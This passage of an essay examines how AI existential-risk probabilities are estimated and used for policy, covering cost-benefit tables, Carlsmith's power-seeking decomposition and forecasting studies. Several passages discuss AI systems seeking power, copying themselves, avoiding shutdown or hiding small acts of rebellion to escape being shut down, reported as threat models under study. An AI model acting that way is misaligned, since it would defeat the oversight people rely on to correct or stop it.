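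People whose betting odds don't behave like probabilities can also lose money for certain. Suppose someone sells two tickets, one for 25 cents that pays $1 if catastrophe happens and one for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. A customer who buys both spends 85 cents and collects $1, so the seller loses 15 cents either way. To avoid this, the researcher Philippe Smets proposed keeping Belief and Plausibility for weighing evidence and converting them into a probability whenever someone has to choose, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains. *Decision under Uncertainty* (2013) raises the question of why anyone should use two levels if the decision depends on a probability anyway. One possible answer is that a bare 25% doesn't show how far the next piece of evidence should move Hana or Ivan. But Bayesians can record this too, by spreading their belief over several possible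 levels of risk, as Emma does with two.

The conversion also depends on how the outcomes are listed. *The Generalized Pignistic Transformation* sets out the formula for Smets's method, which divides ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the probability of catastrophe is C + I/2, which gives Hana 25% but Ivan 49.9%, so whether they agree depends on the formula used. If Ivan split "no catastrophe" into three outcomes, such as AI stalling, governments stopping it and everything going well, his probability would be 0.001 + 0.996/4, or 25% again. Smets answered that people must choose the list of outcomes before they calculate, but that rule doesn't show which list is right.

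*A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) tries to avoid the conversion. It interprets Belief as the highest price at which someone would buy a bet, without requiring them to sell at the same price. Ivan would pay at most 0.1 cents for a $1 ticket on catastrophe and at most 0.3 cents for a $1 ticket on no catastrophe, so nobody could trap him into a certain loss. This works for a gambler, who can refuse to bet, but not for a government, because leaving AI companies alone is also a bet.

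### What a policy costs and how much risk it removes

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how governments use the numbers. They don't object to companies using them for private decisions. But they argue that a democratic government has to justify limits on freedom to the people it restricts, and that it can't do so with a probability nobody can explain. This matters most when a few people bear much of the burden, as they would if a government restricted the open release of AI models. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

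A simple calculation helps to test these claims. Write p for the probability of extinction without the policy, f for the share of that risk the policy removes, L for the loss if everyone dies, and k for the cost. The policy is worth it if

p × f × L > k

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses about $10 million per American life for L, the same figure that US agencies use to assess safety rules. Jones, a Stanford economist, leaves future generations out of his main calculation. The three policies below and their costs and effects are invented. The research programme would cost 1% of GDP per person every year for ten years. The cost of the halt includes the medical and economic benefits that people would miss.

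| Policy | Cost per person | Share of risk removed | Loss prevented if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 2% | If it is 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | $100 | 2% | $200 | $4,000 | $34,000 |
| Large research programme | $8,500 | 10% | $1,000 | $20,000 | $170,000 |
| Long halt to advanced AI | $300,000 | 60% | $6,000 | $120,000 | $1,020,000 |

The tests are worth it if the risk exceeds 0.05%, the research programme if it exceeds 0.85%, and the halt if it exceeds 5%. The largest amounts are unrealistic because the $10 million figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, and few people could pay $1 million to avoid a large one.

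Emma's estimate was 0.2% before she heard any warning, and that is already high enough to justify the tests. A general expression of fear raises it to 0.25%, which doesn't change any decision. A disclosure with a ratio of 9 raises it to 0.93%, which is just enough to justify the research programme. Neither warning comes close to justifying the halt, so a minister who starts from her estimate could take insiders' testimony seriously without treating it as grounds to stop AI development.

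### Do 2% and 17% call for the same response?

A reader commenting under an article by the writer Richard Hanania argued that extinction risks of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because governments should try to cut either one by a few orders of magnitude. In the table, this holds for the tests and the research programme but not for the halt, which at 2% prevents $120,000 of expected loss per person and costs $300,000. So whether the risk is 2% or 17% may not be worth arguing about when discussing safety tests, but it matters a great deal when discussing a halt.

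Jones's more detailed model supports the first half of this. He assumes a one-time risk of 1% and that spending can remove at most half of it, and finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. The best amount is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if the risk is 2%, so quadrupling the risk less than triples the best amount. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

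The model's result depends much more on whether the spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations, with the risk ranging from zero to 2% and the effectiveness of spending varying widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was very low, the measures barely worked, or both. The best amount is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and his other assumptions hold. Jones had to guess how effective the spending would be, since nobody has measured it.

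In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers whether to develop AI if it would bring very fast economic growth but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. Someone who values each doubling of income equally would accept a risk of up to 33%. For people who value each doubling less than the one before, the limit drops to 2% or less. People in between could reasonably accept 2% and refuse 17%. If AI would also halve death rates from disease, even the more cautious people would accept about 25%, because they would be exchanging one risk of dying for another.

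### Does uncertainty favour caution?

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor answer that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it may be higher than people think as well as lower. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, mocks the inference that because nobody has any idea what will happen, "it'll be fine". He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. People would not find it comforting that they had no idea what the ship was going to do.

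Alexander was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, and his criticism doesn't apply as well to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't conclude that everything will be fine or that governments should do nothing. But it does count against treating an unreliable estimate as zero. Suppose a minister is 90% sure the risk is 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance it is 20%. The average is about 2%, which is enough to justify the research programme even though the minister thinks the risk is probably tiny.

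Alexander also writes that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same problem as Ivan's ignorance, because the answer depends on how many outcomes one lists. Alexander himself says that thinking up 99 harmless reasons for the starship's visit does not reduce the danger.

A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay applied their argument to their own policy advice. If the forecasts are so unreliable, the reader asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk? The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to also do some good if it is high.

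The table shows why both conditions matter. Safety tests that also prevented $120 of ordinary fraud and hacking per person would pay for themselves even if the risk of extinction were zero, so they would meet Narayanan and Kapoor's condition. But if the risk is 17%, the tests reduce it only to 16.7%. The research programme fails their condition because it wastes $8,500 per person if the risk is negligible. But if the risk is 2%, rejecting the programme wastes more, because that $8,500 would have prevented $20,000 of expected loss. Policies that help whatever the risk are a good place to start, but a government that adopts only these has in effect assumed that the risk is low.

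Uncertainty about whether a policy works, on the other hand, is a good argument against expensive policies. Suppose the halt is equally likely to remove 60% of the risk or to increase it by 20%, perhaps because development moves to less careful countries. On average, it then removes only 20% of the risk, so the risk has to exceed 15% before the halt is worth its cost. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk on balance, f is negative and a higher p makes the halt look worse. They may therefore disagree with supporters of a halt mainly about f, while most of the public argument is about p.

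Even a perfect estimate of p wouldn't show which policies work. Harford retells a story about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would need. They didn't seriously consider what kind of machine would provide it, and computing shifted to laptops and games consoles. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly recommends examining how a catastrophe would come about, and predicts that the useful interventions will be less sweeping than either side assumes. Estimating f requires that examination. If a quarter of the risk comes from engineered pathogens and a screening rule would stop half of those, the rule removes 12.5% of the total risk.

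The p in the formula should also be the risk if the government doesn't adopt the policy. Another commenter on Hanania's article suspected that many low forecasts already assume governments will step in. Suppose a forecaster thinks regulation is 90% likely, and puts the risk at 0.2% with it and 8.2% without it. The forecaster will report a risk of 1%, but a government that decides not to regulate because 1% sounds low will face a risk of 8.2% by the forecaster's own estimate. It is hard to say, though, what AI development without any precautions would look like. As a different reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed, companies try to make their models controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions.

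### Who has to explain what

An average cost per person doesn't show who pays. If the $100-per-person cost of safety tests fell entirely on one person in a thousand, each of them would lose $100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that those people could fairly demand a better reason than an insider's hunch. Their principle is harder to apply to inaction, because a government that does nothing also exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to, based on a belief that many reasonable people reject.

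Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that people who assign an enormous or infinite value to extinction, because it would prevent countless future lives, can justify any policy with any probability above zero. Homeland Security News Wire similarly complains that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. This objection applies to some calculations but not to the one above, which counts only people alive today and still comes out against the halt at 2% and the research programme at 0.1%.

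One argument for explicit probabilities is that they make officials easier to hold to account. A minister who calls the risk "serious" can use that word to defend almost any policy, but one who says 2% can't justify the halt in the table unless its costs or effects differ from those listed. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, since they ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence along with their numbers. In the preface to the 2026 version, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), they write that they aren't trying to stop anyone from giving probabilities, but want policymakers to understand that no validated method produced them.

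Nobody will be able to check how accurate the minister's 2% was, but auditors could find out within a few years whether the safety tests cost $100 per person and whether they had detected any dangerous models.

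## What would turn a warning into a forecast?

Evan Hubinger's warning fell short of a forecast because he gave only a lower bound and described no earlier events that would show whether it was proving correct. Forecasting researchers have tried several ways to address these problems.

### Six steps to catastrophe

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to build a probability of AI catastrophe out of smaller probabilities. He was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he had drafted the year before, he considered whether AI systems might seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently take control from humanity by 2070. He split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened:

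0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Several reviewers gave their own numbers for the same steps. They included Neel Nanda, now at DeepMind, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both later worked at OpenAI.

| Step, if the earlier ones happen | Carlsmith | Nanda | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% | 25% | 77% |
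| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 63% | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 64% | 20% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 9% | 0.5% | 44% |

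Kokotajlo's product is about 84 times Aschenbrenner's, and only the estimates for the separate steps show why. They differ most on the fifth step, where Kokotajlo's figure is almost five times as high. Aschenbrenner thought that people would probably regain control after a dangerous system went wrong, while Kokotajlo thought they almost certainly wouldn't. Their next biggest difference is over whether anyone will build such systems by 2070.

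A year after the draft, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to a summary of his report, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Readers learn more from a revision like this if the forecaster says which step changed. Raising either the third or the fifth step from 40% to 80% would double Carlsmith's total. But raising the third would mean that alignment looks harder, while raising the fifth would mean that society looks worse at recovering from failures.

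Small errors at each step can produce a large error in the final probability. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points would make the product 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but someone who is too pessimistic about one step is probably too pessimistic about the others.

A long list of steps can also make almost anything look unlikely, as Nate Silver's six stages did with Donald Trump's nomination. According to *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Five steps at 90% each multiply to 59%, and five at 80% multiply to about a third. Kokotajlo had the same worry, and his overall estimate of 65% was well above the product of his own steps. Carlsmith replied in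 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not splitting a claim into steps has the opposite danger, because it can hide how many things must all be true.

The forecaster Eli Lifland argued in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's framing pushes estimates down because it treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many steps. One could instead list what has to go right for humanity to reach safety. If someone gives each of six steps a 60% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or about 5%, when catastrophe needs all six steps, but 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%, when survival needs all six. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought Carlsmith's number was much too low. He also preferred to list the conditions for survival.

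A forecaster can guard against this by working through both lists and seeing whether the two answers roughly agree. Splitting up the risk produces some parts that people can check, though it doesn't show that any of the probabilities is right. Carlsmith's example of enormous damage in the fourth step was more than $1 trillion, which everyone would notice. But the outcomes of the last two steps would be known too late to be useful.

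### Questions that resolve by 2030

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events that would let people judge much sooner whether to change their minds. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff helped find the worried participants. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

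By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of such a catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some participants changed their estimates because of events rather than argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

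Over eight weeks, participants looked for what the institute calls cruxes, meaning questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 the most. To judge a question, one needs three numbers from each participant: the chance of a yes, their estimate of the risk after a yes, and their estimate after a no. The institute gives the example of a participant who starts at 25% and considers a yes 20% likely. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%:

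0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average has to equal her present estimate. If it were 30%, she would have a reason to raise her estimate before getting the answer.

The logarithmic score can measure how much she expects to learn from the earlier question. Her expected penalty on the question of catastrophe is 0.562 if she never hears the earlier question's answer and 0.533 if she does, 5% lower. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce the penalty to zero, so the earlier question is 5% as informative as the oracle. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle.

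One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried after such a finding, and the concerned group would become less worried if years passed without one. For a typical pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to shrink their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This narrowing of about one point, for which the study is best known, is a prediction about 2030, not a result of the discussions.

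Apart from that question, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of AI progress did not matter much to either group, so insiders are unlikely to persuade sceptics of the danger by announcing that models have become more capable.

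The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. The break-ins of July 2026 are closer to such a demonstration than anything that had happened by 2023, but breaking into a company during a test is still far short of an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown.

The institute points out that if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already, so it isn't surprising that no question did better. The median concerned participant also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. A sceptic who thinks the danger is centuries away would learn little about it from the next few years. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, to a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years.

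McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) may have found better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, they interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions, arranged in networks that record how the answers depend on one another. The networks could show how people would react if several questions came out the same way, which the earlier study couldn't determine.

Some forecasts already come with a clear trigger. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. People can check whether a model has passed that test, but it is much harder to check whether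 passing it makes the risk five times as high, because even at 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would happen only about once every 67 years.

### Do small accidents reveal anything about extinction?

Three days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of harm from AI and other causes. The forecasts include losses far below extinction, which Harford says range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. He thinks the smaller losses "might well" be informative about larger risks because people can observe them.

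The Forecasting Research Institute reruns the forecasts in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) every week. Each AI model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the first results. The human figures come from the institute's expert panel, which answered a similar question in May and June.

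| AI kills at least 10% of people | Median of four AI models | Median human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Dario Amodei's 25% was vague and undated, but the same announcement presents it as an estimate of human extinction within the next few decades. Even professional forecasters can apparently make a vague estimate more precise by accident.

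The four models' estimates are not independent, because all four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic and their training data very probably includes many insiders' opinions about doom. Even so, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for Astra.

AI systems have a good record on ordinary questions. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test, ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, also puts the best systems close to human performance, but compares their recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

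Scott Alexander, who discussed the subject with people at the institute, explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* why this record may not carry over to AI risk. About a year earlier, AI models had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. Their long-range forecasts are hard to test because the results can take fifty years to arrive. They also keep underestimating AI, as the best human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. When told to assume rapid AI progress, they raise all their AI-related estimates without working out the consequences.

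Forecasts of losses smaller than extinction can be scored within a few years. For example, experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's study gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, so they should expect at least 1.8 of the 18 to cause one, on average. If the risks were independent and exactly 10% each, the chance that none would cause a catastrophe would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. Five years without a catastrophe would be some evidence against the experts' forecasts, but weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the risks are related.

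How much we can learn about extinction risk from an AI accident depends on its cause. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI might kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, the most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such events could happen just as often in a world where superintelligence would be harmless, so they would hardly affect the case for expecting extinction.

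Incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes are more relevant, and AIRO forecasts these separately. But in rating severity, AIRO treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so an incident could reach that level without killing anyone.

The absence of small accidents would be only mildly reassuring, because an AI system able to defeat humanity might also understand that small acts of rebellion would get it shut down.

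### Paying people to predict one another

The institute's concerned and sceptical participants both considered it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Reciprocal scoring, the method from the 2022 tournament, also relies on other people's opinions, since it rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

The method assumes that forecasters who work harder get closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict their colleagues' answers than to look for the truth themselves. If both hold, each forecaster should expect hard-working colleagues to end up near the truth, and so has a reason to look for it too.

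Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that researchers have tested this method, including on the effects of Covid-19 policies. They accept that its forecasts in these settings were as good as those from traditional scoring. The method suits Covid-19 policies because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy a government didn't choose. But forecasters had a great deal of data on infections, hospitals and deaths, which could lead people who had never met to similar answers.

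Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for extinction. There is so little evidence that extra work may not bring anyone closer to the truth. The medians from the 2022 tournament are also public now, which gives forecasters an easier way to predict each other. Suppose Lena privately puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, but is rewarded for predicting the median superforecaster's answer. She knows the last published median was 0.38%, so her best answer is probably close to that. If a month of research then raised her own estimate to 8%, she would change her answer only if she thought the superforecasters had read the same research.

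As more people base their estimates on the published figure, the estimates could converge without anyone learning anything, and newspapers might report this as a growing consensus. Organisers could ask Lena separately for her own estimate, but they would have no way to reward her for an honest answer. Recruiting people who have not seen the old results would help more, though it would exclude most people who have studied the question.

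### Predictions written down before the results

Insiders can build a track record of forecasts that outsiders can't, because they work on models before anyone else sees them. Before a company tests a new model, each of its researchers could write down the probability of particular results, such as the model detecting that it is being tested or trying to copy itself. An outside group would date and store the predictions, then score each researcher against the results.

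Researchers need to record their predictions before they see the results, because afterwards they may sincerely believe the results were what they expected. Storing every prediction would also prevent people from publicising only their successes, as Roger Babson did.

If a researcher gave each of 60 alarming test results a 10% chance and only one occurred, she could learn within a year or two that she overestimates such dangers. But many of the results would come from the same few models, so she would need more than 60 predictions to be confident.

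Sarma and colleagues make a related recommendation that AI companies measure how much of their research AI does, in a standard format they could share if they needed to coordinate. They expect companies to be reluctant, because a rival or a regulator could use the figures. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which is a good reason not to let a company score its own staff's predictions. A company that already collects such predictions could start by publishing old ones with their outcomes.

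Kokotajlo has the closest thing to a public track record. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly came true. For example, Kokotajlo expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. His predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture now matter more to how AI turns out, so the best track records are in subjects that are becoming less important.

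### Good curves are not enough

A computer model can produce a detailed forecast of disaster even if no one has tested the part that matters. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book, used a simulation called World3 to project population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In its standard scenario, growth continues until resources become too expensive to extract, and then industry and population collapse during the 21st century.

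In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) compares World3 to warnings about AI. He thinks both extend an exponential trend until everyone dies and use charts to make the result look objective. He groups World3 with Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. He also complains that people who make such forecasts like to count what they got right and ignore what they got wrong.

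Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* answer that the book, unlike Ehrlich, presented scenarios and did not predict a collapse by a certain date. They also cite Graham Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, who compared the book's scenarios with what happened between 1970 and 2000 and reported in 2008 that the world had stayed fairly close to the standard scenario.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that World3 has already failed, but it doesn't validate the predicted collapse. Until 2000 the standard scenario mostly showed growth, and a rival model in which growth slows gently would have fitted those years almost as well. Testing World3 before the collapse would require a measure on which the two models' predictions differ earlier, such as how fast the cost of extracting resources rises.

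The same goes for people who correctly predicted rapid AI progress and expect AI to kill everyone, since some people who expect powerful AI to be safe also predicted that progress.

Recht also objects that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, are "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what rich companies already plan to do. A company with enough money can make its own prediction come true. Such a prediction is still useful, since a well-funded plan to build superintelligence makes superintelligence more likely. But Recht is right that it is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. He goes further and claims that AI companies want a machine god to rule the world, even if it kills us, but offers little evidence for this beyond what technologists have said for decades.

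His objection doesn't apply to predictions of unwanted results, because no company plans for its model to deceive testers. Insiders who want to show foresight should therefore predict failures as well as progress.

### Hubinger's sentence, rewritten

A checkable version of Hubinger's sentence might begin, "There is a 12% probability that AI will kill every human being by 8 September 2036, whatever companies and governments do in the meantime." The 12% fits his "more than 10%" and averages over all the policies that governments might adopt.

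The forecaster would then add some questions that can be answered earlier, with a rule for what to conclude from each answer. The illustration below uses invented probabilities, and Hubinger has not endorsed any of it. The sceptic is imaginary and puts the probability of extinction at 0.1%.

| Question | Insider's chance of yes | Sceptic's chance of yes | Insider's estimate of extinction after yes | After no |
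|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, does an outside audit find that AI does more than half of the research at a leading AI company? | 40% | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| By the end of 2028, does METR or a government institute report that a model can copy itself to outside computers and avoid shutdown without human help? | 50% | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| By the end of 2028, does a method for aligning systems more capable than their testers survive six months of attempts to break it by a panel chosen in advance? | 20% | 40% | 4% | 14% |
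| By the end of 2030, does an event driven by AI kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage? | 25% | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| By the end of 2030, does the US, the UK or the EU block the first public release of an AI model on safety grounds? | 50% | 50% | 10% | 14% |

The two estimates in each row, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the insider's present estimate. In the first row, 0.4 × 18% + 0.6 × 8% = 12%. A common mistake is to say that an event would raise the estimate from 12% to 18%, but that its absence would leave the estimate at 12%. That is consistent only if the insider is sure the event won't happen.

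The first question is about the process Hubinger fears, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Sarma and colleagues suggest the same threshold, half of all AI research, for reconsidering the assumption that human-level AI is far away. The auditor would need to decide beforehand how to count research, since a company could report very different shares depending on whether it counts lines of code, experiments or ideas.

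The last two questions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so answers to them can be compared with the panel's. The panel's answers imply roughly a 16% chance of the harmful event by 2031, and its median expert gave a 50% chance that a government would restrict a release by 2030. The exact wording of the question about restricting a release matters. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, though a newspaper might well have described it as a government restricting AI on safety grounds.

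Writing the rules down in advance matters most for the fourth question. A deadly accident might mean that AI is more dangerous than people thought, or it might reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The imaginary insider has committed to the first view. Without that commitment, a forecaster could treat an accident as proof of danger and also treat a lack of accidents as a sign that a takeover is coming.

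The rules don't cover how to update the estimate when several answers arrive together. If the first two questions both resolve yes and the insider treats them as independent evidence, the estimate rises to about 23%. But AI that does most of a company's research is also more likely to be able to copy itself, so the second yes adds less evidence, and a figure between 18% and 23% would be more reasonable. The insider could avoid the problem by giving an estimate for each combination of answers, though five yes-or-no questions would require 32 estimates.

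By 2031 the public could compare the insider's forecasts with the sceptic's. Suppose the first, second and fifth questions resolve yes and the others no. If the questions were independent, this result would be about eight times as probable on the insider's numbers as on the sceptic's. If instead the alignment method survives and everything else resolves no, the result would be about five times as probable on the sceptic's numbers. Both people gave the fifth question 50%, so its answer doesn't affect either comparison, only how worried the insider should be.

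If the insider won, the 18% and the 16% would still be unconfirmed judgments, but the insider could no longer quietly change them afterward.

Sceptics would also have to fill in the last two columns. Marc Andreessen, whose estimate is 0%, would have to enter zero in every row of both, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero.
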